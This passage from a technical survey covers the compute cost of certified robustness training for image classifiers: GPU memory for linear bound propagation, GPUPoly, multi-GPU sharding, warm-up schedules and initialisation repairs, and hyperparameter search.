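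AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. Training took 7.4, 4.4 and 25 hours respectively on part of an Nvidia A100. For most benchmarks, Melis and colleagues used teachers that Mao and colleagues had trained and published. Training the teacher for 2/255 took nearly eight hours on an L4, so starting from scratch would take considerably longer.

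These accuracies are 0.4 to 0.7 points above the MTL-IBP results in the previous table. Part of the difference may come from the different complete verifier that Melis and colleagues used. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy about 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, without a teacher. Tuning the existing loss better improved certified accuracy on that dataset more than the new loss did, although the search took 300 training runs.

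## GPU memory: what fills it and how it is reduced

The attacks in SABR and MTL-IBP lengthen a training step but add little to its peak memory, because the program can free the results of one attack step before it starts the next. Computing bounds also lengthens the step, but it raises peak memory too, because the program has to keep the intermediate results for every layer until it has computed the gradient. With linear bounds and many classes, a training run can run out of GPU memory long before its running time becomes a problem.

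### What a training step stores

A step that uses linear bounds fills memory with five kinds of data:

- The weights, their gradients and the optimiser's own data. Adam, the optimiser that Mao and colleagues use, stores two running averages per weight, so each weight takes up four numbers in total.
- The activations from the clean pass.
- Two bounds for every activation.
- The coefficient matrices from the backward bound pass.
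- Further intermediate results that the gradient depends on, such as the slopes chosen at each ReLU.

Computing gradients also keeps the coefficient matrices in memory longer. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues clears each matrix after propagating it through a layer, so a verifier needs only a few matrices at a time. In training, the gradient for a layer's weights depends on the matrix multiplied by those weights, so the matrices for all layers stay in memory together.

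For CNN-7 with 256 CIFAR-10 images and 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, the minimum sizes are:

| Contents | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam's averages | 4 × 17 million | 0.27 GB |
| One activation per hidden neuron | 230,000 × 256 | 0.24 GB |
| Lower and upper bounds | 2 × 230,000 × 256 | 0.47 GB |
| Coefficient matrices, ten rows, one per hidden layer | 10 × 230,000 × 256 | 2.4 GB |
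| The same with loss fusion | 230,000 × 256 | 0.24 GB |

Every entry except the first depends on the batch size. Actual memory use is higher, partly because batch normalisation produces a second set of values for each layer.

### The size of one coefficient matrix

A coefficient matrix has one row per bounded output and one column per neuron, and the program needs a separate matrix for each image. For K outputs, n neurons and B images, it takes

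$$4 \times B \times K \times n \ \text{bytes}.$$

CNN-7's first two layers have the most neurons. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) lists 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters for the network's five convolutions, with a stride of 2 in the third and 1 in the others. On CIFAR-10, the first two layers therefore have 64 × 32 × 32 neurons each. On TinyImageNet, whose images are twice as wide and high, they have 64 × 64 × 64 each.

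| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Images in the batch | 256 | 100 |
| Rows without fusion | 10 | 200 |
| One matrix without fusion | 0.67 GB | 21 GB |
| One matrix with fusion | 0.067 GB | 0.10 GB |

The TinyImageNet matrix is about 31 times larger, even though the batch is less than half the size, because it has 20 times as many rows and four times as many columns per example. Loss fusion, which bounds the scalar loss instead of each margin, leaves one row per example in both cases. If the program computes upper bounds as well as lower ones, it needs a second matrix of the same size.

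### Measured memory

Xu and colleagues measured GPU memory in the same runs as the training times in earlier sections. They used batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet. The figures are in gigabytes and are evidently totals for all four GTX 1080 Ti cards, since many exceed the 11 GB of a single card.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | Intervals | Linear bounds, no fusion | Linear bounds, fusion |
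|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 4.42 | 7.06 | 20.52 | 10.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 6.58 | 16.78 | out of memory | 27.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 7.18 | 13.50 | out of memory | 21.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 4.74 | 11.34 | 43.68 | 18.58 |
| TinyImageNet | CNN-7 | 4.22 | 7.12 | out of memory | 10.57 |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | 8.55 | 20.55 | out of memory | 34.81 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 10.91 | 24.05 | out of memory | 39.08 |
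| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | 4.31 | 7.05 | out of memory | 11.66 |

All eight runs fit in memory with fusion. Without it, six failed, and ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 came within 1 GB of the 44 GB available. Fused bounds took 1.5 to 1.7 times as much memory as intervals, whether there were 10 or 200 classes.

For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, fusion removes nine of the ten rows and saves 10.18 GB, or about 1.1 GB per row. One coefficient per hidden neuron takes 0.24 GB for this batch, so the program seems to store nearly five numbers per neuron for each row. This is plausible because the ReLU, the batch normalisation and the convolution each produce a new matrix, and the program treats positive and negative coefficients separately at every ReLU.

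The same calculation explains the failure on TinyImageNet. One matrix at the first layer, split across four GPUs, takes 5.2 GB on each. The second layer is just as wide, so two such matrices alone would nearly fill each GPU.

Memory use can grow faster than training time. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes an interval-based method for training networks to withstand rotation, scaling and similar changes. On TinyImageNet, the method used 4.4 GB for CNN-7 and 34.1 GB for a WideResNet, nearly eight times as much, although an epoch took only twice as long.

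Few memory figures for training with linear bounds were published after 2020. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict ranges for physical quantities, using intervals and CROWN from the auto_LiRPA library. They observed that CROWN needed substantially more memory but did not report how much.

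### Splitting the batch

The easiest way to make a training step fit in GPU memory is to process fewer images at once. With several GPUs, each can hold a full copy of the network and process part of the batch, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. The auto_LiRPA documentation gives a command for training ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 that uses multiple GPUs by default, and recommends a smaller batch size for users with only one.

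A smaller batch gives noisier gradients, which can change the result of training. Gradient accumulation avoids this by splitting the batch into pieces and adding up their gradients before each update. Splitting 128 images into four pieces of 32 cuts the memory for activations, bounds and coefficient matrices to a quarter, but leaves the memory for weights unchanged.

For most layers, this changes only the time and the rounding errors. The loss is an average over images, so its gradient is the average of the images' gradients, which can be computed in any order. Batch normalisation is an exception because it uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so each image's output depends on the other images.

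Suppose one channel has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for four images. The full batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24. If the program processes two images at a time, the first pair has a mean of 2, the second has a mean of 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Normalised with the full batch | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
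| Normalised in pairs | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The values for the second and third images change sign, so the next ReLU would let the wrong one through. The bounds change too, because the program divides the radius of every interval by the standard deviation. A radius of 0.5 becomes 0.22 with the full batch but stays at 0.5 with the pairs, so splitting the batch here more than doubles the width of the intervals in the certified loss.

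Mao and colleagues avoid this by computing the statistics once, from the full batch of clean images, and using them for every piece. The extra forward pass needs little memory because it does not have to store anything for a gradient. At CNN-7's widest layer, the activations for 128 CIFAR-10 images take 34 MB, and the program can discard them once it has computed the next layer. The gradient may still differ from that of a full-batch step. In ordinary batch normalisation, part of the gradient passes through the mean and standard deviation, and a program that treats the recorded statistics as constants loses that part.

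Mao and colleagues could not separate this repair's effect on certified accuracy from that of tuning, because their corrections to batch normalisation also made new settings possible. For interval training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, their code reached 93.18% with previously published settings and 93.80% after tuning, compared with 93.10% in the literature.

On the smaller CNN5, the gap between implementations was larger. With the same settings, interval training reached 92.88% certified accuracy in their code and 81.81% in an earlier program. SABR and MTL-IBP gained 1 to 2 points. But this comparison includes every difference between the two programs, and the settings were tuned for CNN-7.

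For TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues also doubled the stride of the last convolution to reduce computation and memory. This cuts the layer's outputs from 131,072 to 32,768 and the weights in the fully connected layer after it from 67 million to 17 million. Storing fewer weights, along with their gradients and Adam's averages, saves about 0.8 GB regardless of batch size.

### Linear bounds for the hidden layers

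Full CROWN needs far more memory than CROWN-IBP because it also carries bounds back from the hidden layers, which requires coefficient matrices with one row per hidden neuron instead of one per class. The 17 GB matrix between CNN-7's first two layers, mentioned earlier, is for a single image. A batch of 256 would take 4.4 TB, compared with 0.67 GB for the same batch if the matrix had only one row for each of ten margins.

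Most of that matrix consists of zeros, since a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the previous layer. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, used this to build GPUPoly, a verifier that computes the same bounds as CROWN in much less memory. They call the neurons on which a given neuron depends its dependence set. If the window is W neurons wide at one layer, then one layer further back its width is

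$$W' = (W-1)\,s + f,$$

where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride of the convolution between the two layers. The window starts at a width of 1, for the neuron itself.

The table applies this formula to CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, starting from the 32,768 neurons of the fifth convolutional layer. The sizes are for one image and ignore the slightly smaller windows at the edges.

| Carried back to | Window | Neurons in the window | Full matrix | Windows only |
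|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 3 × 3 × 128 | 1,152 | 4.3 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Layer 3 | 5 × 5 × 128 | 3,200 | 4.3 GB | 0.42 GB |
| Layer 2 | 11 × 11 × 64 | 7,744 | 8.6 GB | 1.0 GB |
| Layer 1 | 13 × 13 × 64 | 10,816 | 8.6 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Input | 15 × 15 × 3 | 675 | 0.40 GB | 0.09 GB |

The saving shrinks with each step back because the windows grow. The matrix is 28 times smaller than the full one at layer 4 but only six times smaller at layer 1. GPUPoly packs the coefficients for each window into a small dense block, so the GPU can still use fast matrix multiplication.

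GPUPoly also removes rows. It first runs an interval pass, which identifies many stable ReLUs. CROWN treats a stable ReLU exactly, so tighter bounds on its input would not improve its relaxation, and GPUPoly leaves out that ReLU's row. During the backward pass, it regularly recomputes the remaining bounds and drops any row whose ReLU proves stable. GPU threads check the rows in parallel, one row per thread, and a running count gives each remaining row its position in a smaller matrix.

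Few rows remain on a network that has finished certified training. About 2,900 of CNN-7's 230,000 hidden units are unstable after interval training and about 7,900 after MTL-IBP, according to the interval estimates given earlier. If the matrix is still too large, GPUPoly processes the rows in groups that fit into memory. This takes longer, but the bounds are the same because the rows do not depend on one another.

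GPUPoly uses some of the memory it saves to protect against rounding errors. It stores every coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic. CROWN-IBP's code had no such protection, so rounding errors could in principle make its certificates wrong.

Müller and colleagues tested 16 networks on an Nvidia V100 with 16 GB of memory. The GPU version of full CROWN available to them ran out of memory on most of them. GPUPoly handled all 16, including a 34-layer residual network with 967,000 neurons, for which it took a median of 34.5 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image to verify. It certified 229 of the 356 images that this network classified correctly, compared with 126 for CROWN-IBP. Early software may partly explain why full CROWN ran out of memory, since auto_LiRPA's change log lists a memory-efficient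 GPU version of CROWN for convolutional layers in October 2020.

GPUPoly's speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. For an 18-layer residual network with 558,000 neurons, the median time was 16.9 milliseconds after certified training and 397 seconds after adversarial training, even though the adversarially trained network was tested at a much smaller radius. That network had far more unstable ReLUs, and GPUPoly could drop few rows.

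Training would start with the slow case, because a newly initialised network also has many unstable ReLUs. To compute the gradient, a training method would have to store the blocks from every backward pass, including any groups of rows that a verifier could process and discard. Median times also understate how long training would take, because each update would have to wait for the slowest image in its batch. On networks with certified training, GPUPoly takes orders of magnitude longer than the median on some images.

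### Splitting one network across GPUs

Dividing a batch does not help if the computation for a single image is too large for one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore divided the network, using two techniques developed for training large language models. They modified auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on auto_LiRPA. α,β-CROWN is still used, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes its core as linear bounds computed on a GPU combined with branch and bound.

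Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate peak memory for a network with d fully connected layers of h neurons each. Every weight matrix then has h² entries, and so does every coefficient matrix when CROWN bounds a whole hidden layer. If C coefficient matrices are in memory at the same time and the program runs on P GPUs, the number of values on each GPU is roughly:

| Arrangement | Values stored per GPU |
|---|---|
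| One GPU | (d + C)h² |
| Tensor parallelism | (d + C)h²/P |
| Weight sharding | (d/P + 1 + C)h² |

**Tensor parallelism** splits the weights and the coefficient matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own part, and the GPUs then add their partial results. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on two Nvidia A40 cards, using a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two.

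Dividing a block between GPUs loosens the bounds, and the effect grows with network depth. To choose the lines for a ReLU inside a divided block, CROWN needs bounds on its input. Computing these by a backward pass would require communication between the GPUs at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use interval bounds there. On MNIST networks from the 2022 competition, with 256 neurons per layer, this changed the output bounds by at most about 0.00000006 for the shallowest network, 5.6 for the next and 792 for the deepest. The bounds are still valid, but one that is off by hundreds is useless for certifying a margin.

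**Weight sharding**, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin call fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. Each GPU permanently holds a part of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each has the full matrix, which they discard afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

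| Neurons per layer | Layers | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU on two | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

With 1,024 neurons per layer or fewer, the savings were negligible. For the four-layer networks, the formula predicts savings of only 12% to 20% if one to four coefficient matrices are in memory. The difference between the predicted and measured savings probably comes from auto_LiRPA's other data. Four matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers take about 1.1 GB, but the single GPU already held 8.8 GB before it computed any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the library allocates extra buffers that grow with the network, and that sharding avoids some of them. The measured savings may therefore not carry over to other software.

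Each additional GPU would save less memory than the last, because every GPU still needs one full weight matrix and all C coefficient matrices. With four layers and four coefficient matrices, the formula implies that memory per GPU cannot fall below 5/8 of the original, however many GPUs share the weights. All the experiments used two GPUs, so this prediction is untested.

### Slopes take over in branch and bound

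Weight sharding saved almost no memory when Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran the complete verifier, α,β-CROWN. During branch and bound, α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of subproblems at once and optimises a separate lower slope α for every combination of unstable ReLU, subproblem and bounded output. The memory for slopes therefore grows with the number of subproblems in the batch, while the memory for weights stays constant.

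For an MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 problems at a time. Sharding across two GPUs raised peak memory from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB per GPU, because communication between them needed another 4 MB. A large residual network for CIFAR-100 had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, and sharding again raised the peak slightly. For a medium-sized residual network, sharding lowered the peak by about 3%, from 960 MB to 930 MB per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among the GPUs.

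auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* describes an optional setting that makes all hidden neurons in a layer share one set of slopes when the program optimises their bounds. This saves memory on very large models but makes the bounds slightly looser.

### What would differ in training

All these multi-GPU measurements come from verification, and both the memory saving and the running time would be different in training. Coefficient matrices would stay in memory for the gradient, so C would be at least the number of layers. For eight layers on two GPUs, the formula gives a saving of 33% with one coefficient matrix in memory but only 19% with eight. But training also stores gradients and Adam's averages, which the GPUs could also divide between them. The GPUs would have to exchange the weights again during the gradient computation, which would take more time.

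None of this would save much memory for CNN-7, because its weights, gradients and averages take 0.27 GB, while training with unfused linear bounds took more than 20 GB. Dividing the batch reduces nearly all of that memory use and requires far less communication. The slopes are not a problem in ordinary certified training either, because CROWN-IBP sets them by a fixed rule. If training optimised a separate slope for every neuron, margin and image, the slopes could take up to 2.4 GB for 256 CIFAR-10 images, as much as one full set of coefficient matrices.

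Tensor parallelism might work better in training than it did in verification. In verification it loosened the bounds because it used intervals for some hidden layers, but CROWN-IBP already uses intervals for all of them. Tensor parallelism could therefore split the coefficient matrices of a very large network across GPUs without loosening the CROWN-IBP bounds, although Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test this.

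## Why certified training needs many epochs

Certified training takes tens of thousands of steps, even when each step is fast and fits in memory. Training CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs takes about 62,600 steps, and before 2021 the leading schedules were 12 to 20 times longer. Researchers accepted such long runs mainly because training with interval bounds often fails if ε rises too quickly.

### The three phases of a schedule

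A typical schedule has three phases:

1. ε is zero, and the network trains on the ordinary loss.
2. ε rises from zero to its target. This is the warm-up. (Some papers use "warm-up" for the first phase and call this one "ramp-up".)
3. ε stays at its target while the network finishes training. The program usually lowers the learning rate twice in this phase.

Shi and colleagues write a schedule as a sum, so 1+80+79 means one epoch with ε at zero, 80 warm-up epochs in which ε rises, and 79 with ε at its target. In the warm-up, ε rises exponentially for the first quarter and linearly after that. This keeps ε small for longer at the start, when training is least stable.

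Unless the perturbation radius rises slowly, training can diverge or settle on a useless network that ignores its input and gives every image the same scores. The intervals of such a network have zero width, and if it scores all ten classes equally, its certified loss is log 10, or about 2.30. A lower loss is hard to reach at large radii. The interval-trained network of De Palma and colleagues had a certified loss of 1.92 at ε = 8/255. If the loss starts in the thousands, the quickest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights, which leads towards the useless network.

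Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks with warm-ups in which ε rose over 30, 60, 90 or 120 epochs. With the interval loss alone, some networks failed to converge when the warm-up was short. Adding the ordinary loss made training more stable, as did the tighter bounds of CROWN-IBP.

Early training schedules for CIFAR-10 ran for thousands of epochs. Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds for 3,200 epochs, as did Zhang and colleagues with CROWN-IBP. Xu and colleagues needed 2,000 epochs, including 900 for the warm-up.

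### How intervals widen in a new network

Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the initial weights. The width of a neuron's interval before its ReLU is the sum of the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With independent random weights, an affine layer therefore multiplies the average width by n E|W|, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight.

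The ReLU then halves the average width. At initialisation the weights are symmetric around zero, so an interval is as likely as its mirror image. For example, [−1, 5] becomes [0, 5] after the ReLU, and its mirror image [−5, 1] becomes [0, 1]. The widths after the ReLU are 5 and 1, which average 3, half of the original 6. The same holds for any interval and its mirror image, so from one layer to the next

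$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] = \frac{n_i}{2}\;\mathbb{E}|W_i|\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{i-1}].$$

PyTorch's default method, which Shi and colleagues call Xavier initialisation, draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), and the growth factor is

$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n}{4}.$$

In a convolution, n is the number of values under the filter, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has n = 576. The table gives average growth factors from 100 random trials on CNN-7 without batch normalisation. Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialisation, and Kaiming initialisation is common in ordinary ReLU networks.

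| Layer | n | Xavier | Orthogonal | Kaiming (uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 27 | 1.30 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| Second and third convolutions | 576 | 6.00 | 9.58 | 14.70 |
| Fourth and fifth convolutions | 1,152 | 8.48 | 13.54 | 20.77 |
| Fully connected layer | 32,768 | 45.25 | 72.22 | 110.85 |

These factors multiply, so with Xavier initialisation the intervals widen by a factor of 6 × 6 × 8.48 × 8.48 × 45.25, or about 117,000, between the first convolution and the fully connected layer. The first convolution has no ReLU before it, so it widens the input intervals by twice the factor in the table, or 2.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 gives input intervals 0.063 wide, and the average width by the fully connected layer would be about 19,000.

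The growth factors do not depend on ε, so the expected widths are proportional to ε. Starting with a very small ε keeps the certified loss manageable, and training can then reduce the growth factors as ε rises. Shi and colleagues describe the long warm-up as a slow way of finding better initial weights for training at the full ε.

### Why ReLUs become inactive

The other cause they found is that interval training makes too many ReLUs permanently inactive. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is zero or below, the unit outputs zero for every allowed change, so its output interval has no width. An active unit, whose lower bound is zero or above, passes on the full width of its input interval, and an unstable unit passes on part of it. Gradient descent can therefore narrow the final intervals by switching units off.

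A few inactive units do little harm, but a unit that is inactive for an image contributes nothing to classifying that image. An inactive unit also blocks the gradient, which makes it hard for training to switch the unit back on. The imbalance between active and inactive units is worse when the warm-up is shorter.

CROWN-IBP has less of this problem because its linear bounds are exact for active units as well as inactive ones. In one comparison, about 19% of the units in a CROWN-IBP network were active without any special measures. This may be why most of the fixes below did not help CROWN-IBP.

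### Smaller initial weights

Shi and colleagues chose initial weights that keep the growth factor at 1. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is σ√(2/π). Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}.$$

For the fully connected layer of CNN-7, σ is about 0.000076, which is 42 times smaller than the standard deviation under Xavier initialisation. A residual network adds a layer's input to its output, and the width still doubles at each such addition. Halving the weights that follow removes this growth.

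Small weights also shrink the ordinary activations. A layer with n inputs multiplies their variance by about π/n, so 576 inputs make the activations roughly 14 times smaller, and 32,768 inputs make them about 100 times smaller. Batch normalisation scales the activations back up, but it widens the intervals by the same factor, which undoes part of the benefit.

Shi and colleagues measured how much the intervals widened between the input and the last layer of CNN-7 with batch normalisation. In the first epoch, the new weights reduced this widening by a factor of about 110, if the published logarithms are natural. A few epochs later, some of the benefit remained, but the factor was only about two.

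### Batch normalisation in every layer

Earlier networks for certified training often lacked batch normalisation in some layers. The CNN-7 of Xu and colleagues had it after the convolutions but not after the fully connected layer. Shi and colleagues added it after every layer except the last.

Subtracting the mean moves the intervals closer to zero and leaves more units active. To separate this operation from the division by the standard deviation, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 at ε = 8/255 for 160 epochs with each one switched on or off:

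| Subtract the mean | Divide by the standard deviation | Active units | Inactive units | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.4% | 90.6% | 30.09% |
| Yes | No | 13.5% | 84.7% | 31.93% |
| No | Yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 32.22% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 34.42% |

Both operations help, and together they nearly triple the share of active units. The reason the division has this effect is less clear. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes the network easier to optimise, so that training relies less on switching units off.

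### Two penalties during the warm-up

The initial weights affect only the start of training, so Shi and colleagues also added two penalties to the loss. One limits the width of the intervals. If $\hat\Delta_0$ is the average width at the input, $\hat\Delta_i$ the average at layer i and m the number of hidden layers, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{width}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\!\left(0,\; \tau - \frac{\hat\Delta_0}{\hat\Delta_i}\right), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

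A layer adds nothing to the penalty until its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. If they are ten times as wide, the layer contributes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8 before averaging over the layers. A layer's contribution never exceeds 1, so the penalty stays small even when the intervals are very wide.

The other penalty balances active and inactive units. For each layer, the program sums the interval centres of the active units and divides by the absolute value of the same sum for the inactive units. It also computes a similar ratio for the two groups' contributions to the layer's variance. The penalty applies when either ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. For example, if the active centres sum to 3 and the inactive ones to −12, the first ratio is 0.25, which adds (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5 to the penalty.

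Both penalties have the same weight, which falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so the last phase of training uses only the certified loss. The exact starting weight matters little. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed between 33.1% and 34.6% for starting weights from 0.1 to 2.

### Which repairs help

Shi and colleagues tested different combinations of the repairs on CNN-7 at ε = 8/255. The table shows certified accuracy averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of at most half a point.

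| Repairs | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.82% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 28.88% | 30.79% |
| Batch normalisation in every hidden layer | 30.12% | 32.99% |
| The same, with new initial weights | 30.40% | 32.37% |
| The same, with new weights and the width penalty | 31.04% | 33.26% |
| The same, with new weights and the balance penalty | 30.62% | 33.54% |
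| The same, with both penalties but the old weights | 30.71% | 33.66% |
| All repairs | 31.19% | 34.42% |

At 160 epochs, the repairs add nearly 4 points. Adding batch normalisation to the fully connected layer accounts for more than half of that. The new initial weights lower accuracy slightly on their own but add 0.8 points when both penalties are present. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller activations hurt early training, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary classification. They found the new weights more useful in a deeper network, where the intervals widen more.

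The repairs made it possible to train in 160 epochs instead of thousands, but training for only 70 gives lower accuracy than 160. With all repairs, going from 70 to 160 epochs raises accuracy by 3.2 points, while the repairs add only 1.4 points at 70 epochs. A network with batch normalisation and no other repair reaches a higher accuracy in 160 epochs than a fully repaired one does in 70.

### Training times with the shorter schedule

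The repaired method took 9,512 seconds (about 2 hours and 40 minutes) to train CNN-7 for 160 epochs on one RTX 2080 Ti. Each warm-up epoch took 64.0 seconds, compared with 54.8 for plain intervals and 78.5 for fused CROWN-IBP. The initial epoch also took 64.0 seconds instead of 30.0, because the penalties require interval bounds even while ε is zero. Over the whole run, the repaired method took 9% longer than plain intervals.

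The next table compares this with the longer schedules, which all used four GPUs. The times are estimates that Shi and colleagues collected from earlier papers, converted here to GPU-hours.

| Method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Epochs | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (2018) | 3,200 | 31.56% | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | 3,200 | 33.06% | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion (2020) | 2,000 | 33.38% | 58 |
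| CROWN-IBP with a trainable activation function (2021) | 3,200 | 34.92% | 153 |
| Intervals with all repairs (2021) | 160 | 34.42% | 2.6 |

The result for 2018 also needed an extra attack loss. Lyu and colleagues introduced the trainable activation function and verified their network with tighter linear bounds. The best of the five repaired runs reached 34.97%, slightly above their result, in less than a fiftieth of the GPU time.

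Xu and colleagues' run took 52,362 seconds on each of four GPUs, 22 times as much GPU time as the repaired method. The repaired method's shorter schedule accounts for a factor of 12.5. It also used less GPU time per epoch, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, partly because the hardware differed and Xu and colleagues split batches across four GPUs.

On TinyImageNet, the repaired method certified 17.64% of images after 80 epochs, while Xu and colleagues reached 15.86% after 800. Shortening the schedule alone worked less well for a network built from distance functions. When Shi and colleagues cut its training from 800 epochs to 160, its certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35.10% to 31.56%.

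### Schedules since 2021

The repairs have become standard. Mao and colleagues use the new weights, batch normalisation and warm-up penalties for all the interval-based methods in CTBENCH, with these schedules:

| Dataset and ε | Epochs with ε rising | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | 20 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80 | 160 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 120 | 240 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 160 |

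Training on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet begins with one epoch at ε = 0. The paper lists both CIFAR-10 warm-up lengths under ε = 8/255, but the 80-epoch one is evidently for 2/255.

Some of these schedules are longer than those of 2021. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 went from 160 epochs to 240, and TinyImageNet from 80 to 160. No shorter schedule for these benchmarks appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) still cites the 2021 work for shortening the warm-up in its review of earlier research. Methods such as AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, also need an additional run to train the teacher.

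Better evidence that a long warm-up still helps comes from the search by Kaulen and colleagues, which tuned the warm-up length. The allowed range was 10 to 120 epochs at 2/255 and 10 to 195 at 8/255. The paper lists three of the best configurations for each method, with warm-ups of 54 to 108 epochs at the smaller radius and 102 to 163 at the larger one. Total training was fixed at 160 and 260 epochs respectively, so the search does not show whether a shorter run could do as well. On TinyImageNet, however, SABR improved with a shorter warm-up.

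The number of updates per epoch also depends on the batch size. Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 images, while Mao and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, so Kaulen's networks received about a quarter as many updates per epoch. Kaulen and colleagues chose the larger size to make full use of modern GPUs, although preliminary tests had shown that larger batches hurt accuracy. After tuning, their results at 2/255 were still at least as good as Mao's. The number of passes over the data may therefore matter more than the number of updates, although the two studies differ in many other settings.

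### The search for good settings

A search for good settings multiplies the training cost by the number of combinations it tries.

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues considered seven strengths for a penalty on the size of the network's weights, four weights for the robust loss, three training radii and three values of the coefficient α, giving 252 combinations. One run took about ten hours on an Nvidia L4, so trying them all would take about 105 days on a single card. Mao and colleagues narrowed the ranges by judgement where they could. Kaulen and colleagues put the number of evaluations at up to 250 per search.

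Small changes in the weight penalty can matter. For interval training at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.45% with no penalty, 55.99% with a penalty coefficient of 0.000001 and 54.11% with 0.000005. But the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.68 points, so the half-point gain could easily be luck. Repeating every trial with several seeds would help distinguish a real gain from luck, though it would take several times as much computation.

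Kaulen and colleagues tuned between 12 and 14 settings per method, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the lengths of the first two phases. Three values for each of 14 settings would give nearly 4.8 million combinations, so rather than try them all, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination. Each search ran three times with different seeds, for 100 trials each time. The table gives the hours each search took on an Nvidia H100, excluding the complete verification that followed.

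| Dataset and ε | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 51 | 140 | 104 | 117 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 96 | 318 | 227 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 159 | 457 | 297 | 340 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 758 | 1,568 | 1,495 | 1,577 |

The sixteen searches took about 7,900 hours in total, or 11 months on one GPU. For interval training at 2/255, a trial took about 19 minutes on average. With a schedule of 2,000 epochs, the same search would take roughly 1,200 hours instead of 96, so shorter schedules are a large part of why this kind of tuning is practical.

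Tuning made the largest difference on TinyImageNet:

| Method | Clean accuracy, CTBENCH | Clean accuracy, retuned | Certified accuracy, CTBENCH | Certified accuracy, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 26.77% | 32.12% | 19.82% | 21.60% |
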